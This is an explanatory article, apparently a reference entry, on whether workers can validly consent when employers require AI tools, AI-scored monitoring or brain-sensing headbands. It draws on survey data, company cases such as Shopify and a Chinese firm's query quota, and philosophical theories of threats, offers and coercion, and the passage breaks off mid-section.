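# Consent When Employers Require AI Tools, Monitoring or Brain Devices

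## What employers require and what counts as consent at work

In ethics and law, consent is agreement that permits something the other party would otherwise have no right to do. For example, surgery would be an assault without the patient's agreement. Consent has always been somewhat harder to judge at work, because the employer asking for it also pays the employee's wages and can usually stop paying them. An employee who agrees to a drug test may not mind it, or may agree only because of what could happen if they refused.

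Some employers now require staff to use artificial intelligence (AI) tools and enforce this through reviews, pay, promotion or dismissal, which makes it an AI mandate. Others run software that records what workers do and uses AI to score it. A few have tried devices that pick up signals from the brain. These can all be called cognitive augmentation, meaning technology intended to improve or extend a worker's thinking, attention or output, although the label fits loosely when software scores workers for a manager's benefit. The dispute is over how much a worker's consent counts when refusing could mean losing the job.

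### Copilots, monitoring assistants and brain devices

A copilot is an AI assistant built into work software that drafts, codes, summarises or recommends. Many people use AI at work without being told to. Gallup's tracking poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 53% of US employees used it at least a few times a year in August 2026, and 16% used it daily. Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026) reports that European Central Bank economists found 52% of workers in eleven euro-area countries using AI on the job in 2026, up from 26% in 2024.

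Required use is harder to count. In a poll with the broadcaster CNBC, SurveyMonkey (2026) found that only 6% of US workers said their company required AI. The Global Recruiter's *6 in 10 US Companies Require Employees AI Use* (2025) described a poll in which 58% of business leaders said theirs did. The higher figure deserves less weight because a firm that sells AI résumé tools ran the leaders' poll, and more than half of the 58% required AI only of certain employees. Quasa's *Survey* (2026) noted that the lower figure reflects what people know of their employers' rules, not an audit of those rules. Workers can also face pressure to use AI where no rule requires it. In Osmonbekov's *As bosses push workers to use AI* (2026), David Durman, an administrator at the University of Kentucky, described "mounting suggestions" from colleagues and leadership, although the university had no AI directive.

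A monitoring assistant is software that records work activity and uses AI to score it or to infer something about the worker. Workplace monitoring in general is very common, and the simplest kinds are the most common. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports a survey that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran in every EU member state in 2024 and 2025. Employers automatically track the hours of 37% of workers, watch about 14% by camera and monitor the internet use of a similar share. For about 9% of workers, employers monitor what they do on computers, calls or email and also use algorithms to rate or rank them. This is closer to a monitoring assistant, though the algorithms need not involve AI. The combination occurs in office work, and finance is among the sectors with the highest rates of both practices.

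Managers report far more use of software to manage workers than workers do. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed over 6,000 mid-level managers in six of them. In the United States, 90% said their firms had at least one software tool to instruct, monitor or evaluate workers, compared with an average of 79% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. The definition is broad enough to include a program that draws up shift rotas. In the four European countries, 35% of firms used software that evaluates workers, for instance by setting their targets or sanctioning poor performance, compared with 11% in Japan. American firms commonly used tools of every type. European firms were less likely to collect information from workers' calls and emails than to track their hours.

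Neurotechnology covers devices that measure or alter the activity of the nervous system. The kind most likely to be used at work is a headband, cap or earbud that uses electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the head. Workplace brain devices are rare. LAist's *Would you trust your boss with data about your brain?* describes headbands that track the alertness of truck drivers and miners, and an electric power company in China that has reportedly sent workers home when sensors in their hats raised a warning. The devices are rarer still in offices. The software company SAP, the computer maker Dell and the property firm JLL have each tried EEG equipment from the Californian company Emotiv, to personalise training, schedule breaks and compare office layouts, and Emotiv calls all three projects experiments. Sosa Navarro (2026), a scholar of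 international law, discusses what she calls a hypothetical scenario in which law firms bill clients for a lawyer's measured attention instead of hours.

Brain-sensing devices are already consumer products, though. *Neurable launches its newest brain-scanning headphones* (Cooper, 2026) describes a pair that tracks the wearer's brainwaves during work and leisure. California has legislated ahead of the practice. On 30 September 2026, its governor signed a law restricting workplace AI surveillance that infers emotions or collects nervous-system data, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

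### The employer's right to direct work

An employment contract leaves much of the work unspecified. While a plumber might agree to fit a particular boiler, an employee agrees to do, within limits, whatever the employer directs. The economist Ronald Coase based his 1937 account of why firms exist on this feature. In common-law countries, the traditional rule is that an employee must obey lawful and reasonable orders. An employer who replaces one filing system with another therefore needs no fresh agreement from the staff, since they agreed in advance to take direction on such matters.

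The consequences of refusing depend on where someone works. In the United States, employment is at will by default, so either side may end the job at any time, with or without a reason, unless the reason is illegal, such as race, religion or retaliation for certain complaints. Many union contracts require just cause instead, and a Montana statute sets a similar requirement after a probationary period. In other countries, the employer usually needs a reason. A 1982 convention of the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, states the common standard, which is a valid reason connected with the worker's capacity or conduct or with the operational needs of the business. Britain and Germany never ratified the convention but have similar statutes, which protect employees after a qualifying period.

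Dismissal protection lets a court or tribunal decide whether an employer's order was reasonable. It does not give workers a right to refuse, because refusing a lawful and reasonable order is misconduct and can justify dismissal. Under employment at will, no one outside the firm need ever consider that question. If claims offices in Ohio and Leeds issued the same instruction, the Leeds staff might still lose their jobs for refusing it, but their employer would have to defend the instruction to a court or tribunal.

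### What consent does, and when it succeeds

A person who consents waives a right. If she has a right that others not read her letters, everyone else has a duty not to read them, and her consent releases a particular reader from that duty for particular letters. Consent is therefore unnecessary when the other party already has the right to do something, and asking for it is a courtesy. Consent also covers only what she agreed to, so permission to record calls for training purposes does not include permission to analyse them for signs of depression.

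Workers cannot waive certain rights. For example, a worker cannot lawfully agree to work for less than the minimum wage, however much she wants the job, because her agreement would put pressure on all the others to accept less too.

Valid consent is agreement that succeeds in waiving a right. The usual conditions for it came largely from medicine, above all from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which judges wrote after trying doctors for experiments on prisoners. The person must have adequate information about what she is agreeing to and the capacity to understand it and decide. She must agree voluntarily, without the kinds of threat or pressure that make consent invalid. Which kinds those are is the most contested part of the subject. She must also be able to withdraw.

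In November 2025, the 194 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a Recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It says that any use of brain devices at work should be strictly voluntary and based on the worker's "prior, free and informed consent", with an active opt-in and the option to leave at any time. It also warns that such systems can create implicit pressure to comply. The Recommendation guides national legislators but does not directly bind employers.

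Working adults' capacity to consent is rarely in doubt. Informing them is harder than it seems, because an employer that buys an AI monitoring product may not know everything the software can infer. Withdrawal causes the most confusion because it can mean either leaving the job or refusing the monitoring or the headband while keeping the job. An employee can nearly always resign, and neither American nor British courts will order someone to keep working. But UNESCO's opt-out must let workers refuse and keep their jobs if it is to protect anyone. Defenders of mandates can reply that no one thinks a chef needs the option of keeping the job while declining to cook. This is a good reply when the requirement really is part of the job, so much depends on which requirements belong to the job and which the employer has added.

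Workers may be taken to consent by signing a form, clicking through a notice, or just continuing to come to work. In 2002 the Texas Supreme Court held, in a case about the oil services company Halliburton, that an at-will employee who kept working after notice of a new arbitration scheme had accepted it. Continuing to work is weak evidence that someone has willingly given up a right, even if the rule may be a sensible way to decide which terms govern a contract.

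### The claims handler

Suppose an insurance claims handler has spent twelve years settling household and motor claims. She reads the file, checks the policy, rings the claimant, decides what to pay up to a set limit and passes larger claims to someone more senior. She is good at the job, she needs the salary, and there are two other insurers within commuting distance. Her workplace is a likely place to find AI in use, since Gallup found that 29% of US finance employees used it daily, a higher share than in any industry except technology.

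In the spring her employer, an insurer, tells her to use an AI copilot. It summarises each file, recommends a settlement figure and drafts the letter, and her annual review will take account of how much she uses it. In the autumn the insurer announces that a monitoring assistant will analyse all her activity, including her keystrokes, screens, emails, and the words and tone of her calls. She has to click "I agree" to log in. The following year it tells staff to wear EEG headbands at their desks so that software can estimate their attention and suggest breaks. She agrees each time because she believes, with reason, that she would otherwise lose her job.

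The insurer may have good reasons. It has a backlog, and people with flooded kitchens are waiting for money. Two handlers looking at the same damage sometimes offer sums hundreds of pounds apart, which is unfair, and handlers make mistakes when they are tired.

The instruction to use the copilot is an order about how to do the work. On the face of it, she has no right to keep settling claims by her old method, so she has nothing to waive by consenting. An English court took roughly this view in 1984, when tax officers refused to operate a new computer system. The judge held that employees must expect to adapt to new methods, so long as the employer trains them and the new skills are not unreasonably hard to acquire. If the copilot is like the tax computer, her yes in the spring only acknowledged the order. But the comparison could fail, because the tax system took over record-keeping, whereas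 the copilot recommends the decision she was hired to make. If her real task becomes approving figures she has no time to check, while her name still goes on the letter, she could fairly argue that the employer has replaced her job with one her original agreement never covered.

The monitoring notice affects her privacy, which she did not sign away by taking a job. The insurer is entitled to know whether she does her work, and supervisors listened in on claims calls long before AI. But "all activity" also covers a message to her sister at lunch, a call to a clinic, and things she never told anyone that software may guess, rightly or wrongly, from how she types and speaks. She has a right to privacy that she can waive, and clicking at the login screen is supposed to waive it, but it is doubtful how much she knew when she clicked. The monitoring also began before the autumn, because the copilot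 has been creating a record of her judgment since the spring by logging every recommendation she overrides.

The headband touches her body and takes a signal from her brain. An employer's right to direct work does not ordinarily extend that far, although it does extend to the body in some ways, such as when builders must wear hard hats or airline pilots must pass medical examinations. The headband is different because she cannot control the electrical activity it picks up from her scalp the way she can decide not to write an angry email.

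But the headband may not be the worst of these tools. Nita Farahany, a Duke University professor who advises lawmakers on mental privacy, said in an article republished by LAist that neural data, the information such devices produce, currently reveals less about workers than their keystrokes, social media activity or heart rate. If she is right, the insurer may have learned more about its employee in the autumn, from equipment already on her desk, than it will from the headband. The UNESCO Recommendation accounts for this by also covering eye-tracking and heart-rate data, because they too can support inferences about a person's state of mind.

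An employer's case for requiring a device also depends on what the device is for. A drowsiness detector in a lorry cab might prevent a death, and it protects other road users, who never agreed to share the motorway with an exhausted driver. At a claims desk, the insurer can point only to slower work and missed details, so its case for demanding the headband is weaker. That doesn't settle whether a handler has validly consented if she agrees to wear one knowing all this and wanting to keep her job.

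## How an AI tool becomes a condition of keeping the job

The claims handler learned about her copilot and its place in her annual review from the same instruction, but at the firms whose mandates are best documented, the tool generally came first and the consequences later. An employer buys licences, invites staff to try the tool, counts who does, and later uses the count in reviews, pay or dismissal. Some firms skip steps or move through them quickly. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase asked its engineers to sign up and fired some of them about a week later.

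### The announcement

Shopify, a Canadian company that makes software for online shops, went from encouraging staff to use AI to requiring it within a year. In the summer of 2024 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, used AI agents to prepare a talk and encouraged everyone to "tinker" with the technology. In late March 2025 he told staff in a memo that "reflexive AI usage", meaning turning to AI by habit, was a "baseline expectation". He soon posted the memo on X because someone was leaking it.

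Workplace Journal's *Shopify CEO calls for reflexive AI use as "baseline expectation"* (2025) reproduces most of Lütke's memo. Employees could direct their own learning and choose from many tools, but Lütke did not think they could "opt out of learning the skill of applying AI in your own craft". They were welcome to try, but he could not see it working out. The expectation also applied to executives, according to Tom's Hardware's *Shopify CEO*.

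An expectation has no consequences for an employee until someone acts on it. Shopify's expectation that employees use AI had force because the same memo made AI use a subject of performance and peer reviews.

### Licences, training and deadlines

Before a company pays for an AI tool, few employees can use it at work, so nobody can infer much from an employee not using it. Once everyone has an account, a manager can see which accounts are unused and ask about them.

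Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, bought licences for two coding assistants, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, but thought engineers were adopting them too slowly. He told them on the company's messaging system to "at least onboard by the end of the week", and said that anyone who had not done so would meet him on Saturday to explain why. "You don't have to use it every day yet," he wrote, which made it fairly clear that daily use would come later. In August 2025 he told a podcast that some people at the meeting had good reasons, such as having just returned from a trip, and that he had fired others who did not. ITPro's *Punishing workers for refusing to use AI is a terrible idea* reports that he conceded his approach was "heavy-handed". Since he had only asked engineers to set up a tool, he was punishing them for ignoring him at least as much as for avoiding AI.

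In 2023 Eric Vaughan, chief executive of the software company IgniteTech, tried to persuade staff to adopt AI by introducing "AI Mondays", when they could work only on AI projects. He put the cost at a fifth of the payroll for a quarter. Within about a year, he had replaced nearly 80% of the workforce.

Few employers give staff a day a week to learn AI. Jobs for the Future, an American work and education non-profit, found that only 36% of workers had the training and resources they needed to use AI in their jobs, down from 45% a year earlier (Reese's press release *Worker Anxiety Over AI Is Growing*, 2026). The consultancy Deloitte found that executives spend 93% of their AI budgets on technology and 7% on helping staff adopt it. IgniteTech would come closer to providing the training the English judge expected in the tax officers' case than a firm that gives staff only a login and a target.

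### Counting use

Employers can measure AI use by counting logins, hours, questions sent or tokens, the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that AI companies count to measure and bill for use. In November 2026 the Washington Post reported that some workplaces "are requiring employees to use a specific number of tokens" and that others require a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes the report at length. Amazon once ran a leaderboard of staff AI use. Technology workers coined "tokenmaxxing" for running up their token counts.

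Economists at the University of Hong Kong studied a usage quota at a large Chinese medical-device company, which they call MedTech Corp (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026, *When Less Is More*). On 1 March 2025, the company gave roughly 5,000 employees outside production, including sales staff, engineers and administrators, an internal AI assistant that searched technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. With it, a salesperson preparing for a hospital visit could put together a customer profile and a pitch in about ten minutes, compared with 40 to 60 by hand.

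Use of the company's AI assistant was voluntary for thirty days, and only 14.8% of employees tried it in the first month. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered everyone to send it at least 200 queries a month, or about ten every working day. Employees who missed the target received a formal warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, for repeated failure. The assistant's screen showed each employee a running total.

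### Reviews, pay and dismissal

MedTech's penalty was small and its rule exact, so employees could at least work out what would happen if they refused. The consequences of a review are harder to predict. At Shopify, a manager and several colleagues judge whether someone uses AI well enough, and that judgment can affect a raise, a promotion or a layoff decision. Lütke also wrote in his memo that before asking for more staff, "teams must demonstrate why they cannot get what they want done using AI". This puts pressure on the whole team, because one member who prefers to work without AI can weaken the team's case for hiring.

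CXM's *Majority of U.S. Companies Now Require AI Use, Survey Finds* reports that 58% of US companies require AI. Of those companies, 65% offered hesitant employees extra training or coaching, but 36% moved them to other roles, 35% blocked promotions, 32% reduced their responsibilities and 10% had dismissed people. These are business leaders' own answers, so they are better evidence of which penalties employers use than of how often they use them.

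Vaughan has become firmer about dismissal over time. *This tech CEO fired 80% of his workforce over AI resistance* (Stoller, 2026) reports that at a conference in June 2026 he said some people still told him, after all the training, that they were not going to do it. If he did it over again, he said of replacing them, "I would have started with that first". An employer who took this advice would remove a reluctant worker's chance to try the tool, complain about it or change her mind. The explanation of why his staff left also comes from Vaughan, and a figure as high as 80% may well include people who would have used AI but no longer fitted the company he wanted to build.

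Where the law requires a reason for dismissal, an employer might have to explain to a tribunal why it sacked a competent claims handler for sending an AI tool 150 queries instead of 200. Whether the threat of dismissal is coercive depends on arguments about threats and offers, which the next section covers.

### How many workers face a mandate

Gallup, which runs some of the largest surveys of American workers, asks whether people use AI and whether their employer has adopted it, but it has published no figure for how many must use it. SurveyMonkey's 6% remains the most direct figure from workers, though many more report pressure. In the American Psychological Association's Work in America survey, which the Harris Poll conducted online with 2,017 respondents in spring 2025, about one in five workers felt their employers were pressing them to use AI, and about three in ten worried about falling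 behind if they didn't (Chan and Stolle, 2025, *Worker attitudes toward AI, technology, job security, and retraining*). The National Academies reported Stolle's view that feeling obliged to adopt AI just to keep up is a new source of stress at work. Pressure seems to be heaviest on those with the least standing to resist it. The Society for Human Resource Management's *Navigating AI in the Workplace* (2026) found that 45% of entry-level and early-career workers reported pressure to use AI.

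The 58% figure, from AIResumeBuilder.com's 2025 survey of 1,295 US business leaders, is hard to reconcile with what employees report. In February 2026, 41% of the 23,717 employees in Gallup's survey said their organisation had adopted AI at all, according to Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*. By the second quarter it was 47%, as Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports. The share of employees whose organisation has adopted AI should be higher than the share of companies that have adopted it, because the largest organisations are among the likeliest to adopt AI and employ a large share of the workforce. If fewer than half of employees worked somewhere that had adopted AI, it is unlikely that 58% of companies already required it the year before. Some employees may not know what their employer has bought, but probably not enough of them to explain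 the difference.

Many workers also fear that AI will cost them their jobs whether they use it or not. Gallup found in 2026 that 27% of US workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier (Saad, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, 2026). Kemp reports that 18% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI or automation would eliminate their job within five years, compared with 23% in organisations that had adopted AI. *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears* (Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues, 2026) found that the average worker put the chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20%.

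A worker who fears losing her job to an AI tool has a reason to hide how much of her work it can do. Managers seem to recognize this fear more readily than other motives for resisting AI. Leaders in the AIResumeBuilder.com survey most often attributed resistance to fear of job loss and doubts about accuracy. In the Gallup polling that Sanders (2026) reported for the Associated Press, non-users often said that they preferred to work without AI, objected to it on ethical grounds or worried about the privacy of their data. Training would do little to change an ethical objection, and some of these workers may have legally protected religious grounds for refusing.

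### The employers' case

Lütke's memo contains most of the argument for mandates. He wrote that Shopify has to "keep running just to stay still", and that in a company growing by 20 to 40% a year everyone must improve at that rate to keep their place. He also called using AI well "an unobvious skill", and thought that many people write one prompt, get a poor answer and give up before the tool becomes useful. On this account, a mandate is justified because people who want the skill will not choose to go through the first bad hours of learning it.

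MedTech's records support the claim that voluntary use starts slowly. After the order, 31.2% of employees used the assistant for the first time in April and a further 9.1% in May. By the end of June, 59.1% had used it at least once. The order applied to every branch on the same day, so Gong and colleagues could not compare these figures with those of a branch without a mandate, and a month-old tool would have gained some users anyway. But an increase this large so soon after the order is hard to explain without it. Even with the order, about four in ten employees had not sent a single query after three months.

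There is less support for the argument that requiring employees to use a tool helps them learn its value. Someone who finds a tool useful should keep using it after meeting the target, but under the 200-query rule, 95% of active employees' monthly totals were 220 or lower, and 12% were exactly 200.

Branches complained that the target took too much time, and in July 2025 MedTech's headquarters halved it. Headquarters announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice, so some branches took it as binding and others as guidance. Nineteen branches switched at once, others switched later, and fifteen kept enforcing the old target of 200 until the end of the year. Neither the branches' earlier AI use nor the make-up of their staff predicted when they switched, so the economists could properly compare branches that had switched with those that had not.

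Employees in branches that switched sent about 29 fewer queries a month, a drop of 30%. Repeated and off-task queries accounted for 90% of the drop, and the change in useful ones was too small to distinguish from zero. Among sales staff, monthly sales rose by 7%. That estimate comes from a little over 500 people in eight branches, and the economists cannot tell whether salespeople gained from spending less time on the quota, using the assistant better or avoiding a rush at the month's end. The comparison shows that an employer can set a requirement high enough to reduce its own sales, but it does not show that MedTech would have done better with no mandate, because it compares a heavy mandate with a lighter one.

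Competition gives a firm a reason to want better work, but requiring employees to use AI helps only if it improves their work. In Kemp's figures, 65% of employees in organisations that had adopted AI said it had made them more productive, but only about one in ten strongly agreed that it had transformed how their organisation worked. Chief executives in four countries reported that AI had little effect on productivity over the previous three years. Some of the tools available in those years were much weaker than those on sale in late 2026, so the employers' argument may be stronger now than these findings suggest.

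Some large employers had already lost confidence in counting how much their staff used AI. *Tokenminimizing* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that Meta, Uber and AT&T were capping staff use of AI and that Amazon had scrapped its leaderboard. The following month, ABC News reported in *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026) that costs were rising without a similar increase in productivity. An employee at such a firm could face pressure to use AI one year and a limit on it the next. Quotas persisted, though, and the Washington Post was still describing them in November.

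An employer can also get people to use AI without ordering them to. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford and two colleagues spent nearly two years observing two divisions of a law firm that had the same drafting tool and were almost identical in practice area, size and pay. One manager presented the tool to paralegals as a way to produce documents faster. The other asked which tasks bored them and what they had always wanted time for. Paralegals in the second division used the tool 58% more, according to *Want Employees to Embrace AI?*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI). They also got formal training, weekly lunches to share what they had learned and time to experiment, so the manager's pitch cannot explain the whole difference. With only two divisions, the managers themselves might account for much of it. The result still counts against the idea that reluctant staff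 need a threat, because the division that used the tool more had the more generous manager. That manager's approach did take up paid hours, which a quota appears to save.

### Faked use and hidden refusal

Under the 200-query rule, 31% of the queries that MedTech's employees sent were exact repeats of their own earlier queries that month or had nothing to do with work. Each working day in the first half of a month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7 or 8%, as people hurried to reach 200. Some repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, but employees would have no reason to make those mainly before a deadline, and the share of repeated and off-task queries fell to 18% under the lower target. The measure could also miss many repeats, because it wouldn't count an old question with one word changed.

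A worker can meet a usage count without using the tool for any real task. The claims handler could open the copilot on every file, let it write a summary, and then read the file and work out the settlement as she always has. She would lose a few minutes per claim but keep her own judgment, which may be what she wanted to protect. Her employer would record her as a frequent user but would not learn whether the tool was any good.

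Some employees under pressure to use AI exaggerate to their bosses how much it has helped, even when it has slowed them down, according to Hale's *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (2026). Dunham (2026), in *Why employees fake AI adoption, and how you can win them over*, draws on two Harvard professors to distinguish complying with a requirement from adopting a tool. In an April 2026 Founder Reports survey, 17% of workers in workplaces that required AI said they regularly fixed co-workers' AI output, though the survey used a paid online panel and the figure is a rough guide at best.

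People also have a reason to hide real AI use. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments published in *The Leadership Quarterly* in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. The supervisors knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the report's quality. They trusted 68% of employees who had not used AI and 24% of those who had. The same suspicion appeared in workplaces that encouraged AI. If managers behave this way outside experiments, an employee whose firm requires AI could get a worse review for avoiding the tool but lose her manager's trust for using it.

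Fewer of these problems would arise if employers asked staff before setting the rules. In the Jobs for the Future survey, 56% of workers said their employers had not consulted them about their use of AI tools at work. The Star's *US survey shows workers lukewarm about AI without clear rules* (2026) describes another survey, led by King's College London and published in July 2026, in which 42% of participants said they had begun limiting their use of chatbots because of privacy concerns. Participants also complained that they could not opt out at work.

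An employer that discovers faked use can stop counting queries or start checking what people type. The Hong Kong economists could tell genuine queries from filler only because MedTech had kept the full text and time of every query, which an AI model then sorted by relevance to each employee's job. Headquarters had not examined these records before it halved the target. A firm that wanted to reward good use instead of frequent use would have to check the queries, which would make its copilot a monitoring tool as well.

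## When the threat of losing a job undermines consent

An insurer might tell a claims handler who has worked there for ten years to wear an EEG headband or leave. It might also tell an applicant that she will get the job if she agrees to wear one. The employee seems to face a threat and the applicant seems to receive an offer, although both have the same two options, a job with the headband or no job at that insurer. Philosophers disagree about whether this difference matters and whether it could make the applicant's consent valid and the employee's invalid.

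### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern theories of coercion start from an essay that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. Nozick held that coercion requires a threat, and that a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than in a baseline situation, the "normal and expected course of events". A highwayman who says "your money or your life" is making a threat because the traveller would otherwise have kept both. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, observes that most work focused on coercion since Nozick has also explained it by how the victim's situation changes.

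The normal course of events can itself be terrible, as in one of two cases from Nozick that Zimmerman (1981) discusses in *Coercive Wage Offers*. A slave owner who beats his slave every day proposes to skip a beating if the slave does an unpleasant job. Compared with an ordinary day this is an offer, but it seems coercive, so Nozick allowed a second baseline, what morality requires, which is that nobody beat or own the slave. In the other case, a dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 starts to demand an unpleasant task as well. Morality presumably requires the dealer to sell nothing, so by the moral baseline he is making an offer, yet he seems to be threatening the addict. Nozick therefore used whichever baseline the recipient prefers, which is the moral one for the slave and the usual sale for the addict.

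On this test, the employee of ten years receives a threat, because she normally keeps her job without wearing a headband and wants that to continue. The applicant receives an offer, because she expects nothing from the insurer. But what counts as normal can change. In an office that replaces its software every year, a new tool may be normal. An employer can also change what is normal just by keeping a requirement in place. Once everyone at the insurer has worn a headband for three years, letting an employee take hers off in return for a pay cut will seem like an offer.

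Alan Wertheimer's influential book *Coercion* (1987) distinguishes three baselines for judging whether a proposal is a threat or an offer. *Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on the book, illustrates them with a man who will rescue a drowning swimmer for $10,000. The statistical baseline is what would predictably happen without the proposal. The swimmer would drown, so by this baseline the proposal is an offer. By the moral baseline, it is a threat if the man already had a duty to rescue him. The phenomenological baseline is the position the swimmer feels he is in. An insurer and its staff could agree on every fact about a headband rule and still disagree about whether it was a threat, because they were using different baselines.

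### Wrongful proposals and reasonable alternatives

Wertheimer relied on the moral baseline to judge whether an agreement binds. In *Just Bargains*, Gauthier sets out Wertheimer's two conditions for A to coerce B. First, A must propose to violate B's rights, or to fail in an obligation to B, if B refuses. Second, A must leave B with no reasonable choice except to accept.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, compares two cases to show why rights seem to matter. A private pharmacist charges a sick man a fair price of $50 for medicine he urgently needs. A publicly funded pharmacist, whose job is to dispense the same medicine free, demands a $50 kickback for it. Each customer has little choice but to pay, yet only the second could reasonably demand his money back, because he already had a right to the medicine.

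On this view, whether the threat of dismissal undermines a worker's consent depends on what employers owe their staff. If the insurer needs a good reason to dismiss the handler, as British law roughly assumes, then threatening to dismiss her over a headband may be a threat to violate her rights. If it needs no reason, as employment at will assumes, the same threat involves no violation. Wertheimer's baseline concerns moral rights, which may differ from local law, so a worker in Ohio could think that a lawful dismissal would still wrong her. Nozick took a starker view in 1974, writing that a worker who must choose between a bad job and starving chooses voluntarily, provided the people who narrowed her options "each acted voluntarily and within their rights".

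An applicant can have rights too, even though she has no right to the job. Wertheimer accepted that an employer who offers a job on condition of sex makes the applicant worse off than she has a right to be. As Gauthier explains it, his reason was the effect on applicants in general, since employers who are forbidden to make that demand still need staff and will probably hire them on better terms.

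The requirement that the victim have no reasonable alternative is more doubtful. In *Economic duress as contextual disqualification*, Kiener and Patterson (2026) imagine a manufacturer whose machine breaks down just before a deadline. Only its regular supplier can provide the part in time, and it demands five times the usual price. Paying would do about as much damage as missing the deadline, so either choice would be reasonable, yet Kiener and Patterson think the supplier coerces the manufacturer. They borrow the philosopher Joel Feinberg's distinction between coercive pressure, which is how much worse refusing would be than complying, and coercive burden, which is how bad the two options are added together. A handler who dreads the headband almost as much as unemployment is under little pressure in Feinberg's sense, but she carries a heavy burden because both options are bad for her.

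The supplier case is not decisive, because the supplier did not break the machine. The supplier may be profiting unfairly from someone else's bad luck, which is different from coercion.

### Coercion, exploitation and bad luck

Zimmerman thinks it is a mistake to decide whether employers are acting rightly before deciding whether they are coercing workers, as rights-based theories require. If people had to judge in that order, finding coercion would add nothing to what they already knew. Yet socialists and defenders of the free market have long argued about whether wage labour is coercive because both sides believe that coercion counts against it. Zimmerman thinks coercion is wrong, unless something outweighs it, because it takes away the freedom of a victim who strongly wants not to face the choice at all.

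He therefore keeps the normal course of events as the baseline and argues that a genuine offer can still be coercive. A wage offer is coercive when workers would strongly prefer a different starting point that is technologically and economically feasible, and the employing class prevents them from having it. The slave owner's proposal improves the slave's day, but it meets these conditions because the owner keeps him from the freedom he would much prefer.

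Zimmerman explains "prevents" with a story about an island. A factory owner kidnaps a worker, abandons him on the beach and returns the next day to offer him a job far worse than those on the mainland. The island's only other factory owner, whose jobs are just as bad, finds the worker first and makes the same offer. The worker's options are the same whoever makes the offer. Both owners exploit him, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper put him on the beach. If a storm had washed him ashore, he would have been just as unable to reach the mainland, but nobody would have coerced him into being there.

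The same distinction applies to a handler who has few other places to work. If the two other insurers within commuting distance are not hiring, her employer might take unfair advantage of the situation, but it did not cause it. If her employer holds her to a non-compete clause that bars her from working for them, it has removed her alternatives itself and is more like the kidnapper. Exploitation can also occur without any pressure. Suppose her employer uses the copilot's record of every recommendation she overrides to train a system that will do her job, and pays her nothing extra. She could have a fair complaint about the terms even if she had agreed to them happily.

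Zimmerman listed actions that might count as preventing an alternative, such as breaking unions, resisting safety regulations and threatening to move factories, but he did not claim that real wage offers meet his conditions. In Youngstown, Ohio, workers and local supporters tried to buy a steel plant that its owner was closing, but nobody would lend them the capital. Zimmerman left open whether refusing to lend was preventing an alternative or only failing to help with one.

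Lawrence Alexander objected in 1983 that Zimmerman's conditions are too easy to meet. As Anderson explains in a survey also called *Coercive Wage Offers*, workers would always prefer that owners give them their capital for nothing, so every owner who keeps it would count as preventing something better. Every unpopular office rule would also meet the conditions, because the employer could always drop it. Zimmerman can answer that declining to give someone a benefit is different from blocking her way to one. That answer works for an insurer that merely refuses to offer a job without a headband, but not for one that tells an existing employee to wear one, because the insurer is taking away the situation she prefers and already had.

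Garnett suggests that these disputes confuse two senses of coercion. In one sense, coercion is a wrong that can make an agreement invalid, and Garnett accepts that this sense depends on rights. In the other, it is something bad in a person's life: having to act on someone else's will. A starving man who sells a kidney for $1,000 is subject to the buyer's will even if the buyer violates none of his rights. He would be just as subject to it if the buyer paid him a million dollars, though it would be much harder to say that the buyer had exploited him. A handler might therefore give valid consent to the headband and still have a worse life because she had to act on her employer's will, and her signed form would not answer that complaint.

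### Free one by one, unfree together

The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen imagined ten people in a locked room with one key, which will let only one of them out. Any of them may use it to leave, so long as nobody else has. Each person is therefore free to go, but at least nine will stay whatever anyone does, so together they are unfree. Cohen thought workers under capitalism were in a similar position. As Anderson summarises him, each worker might be able to escape wage labour, for instance by starting a business, but they could not all do so.

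Suppose one of the two rival insurers has one vacancy and doesn't use headbands. The handler could apply for the job, and so could any of forty colleagues. A manager could truthfully tell each of them that they can leave, but not that they all can. This doesn't show that any particular signature is invalid. Cohen's argument concerns what the staff can do together, and someone who could have had the job but didn't want it was hardly under duress. But the handler's employer can't conclude from forty separate agreements that its staff as a group had a real choice about headbands.

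### Why a wrongful penalty spoils consent

A person can be under heavy pressure and still give valid consent. Dougherty (2019), in *Why does duress undermine consent?*, illustrates this with the example of a struggling nightclub. A man tells the owner that unless she lets him into the VIP area, he will stop coming, which will cost the club $1,000 in profit. In another version, he threatens to spread false rumours that will cost it the same amount. The owner lets him in both times. She is equally desperate and acts just as voluntarily in each case, so her state of mind cannot explain why her consent is valid when he threatens to stay away but invalid when he threatens to lie.

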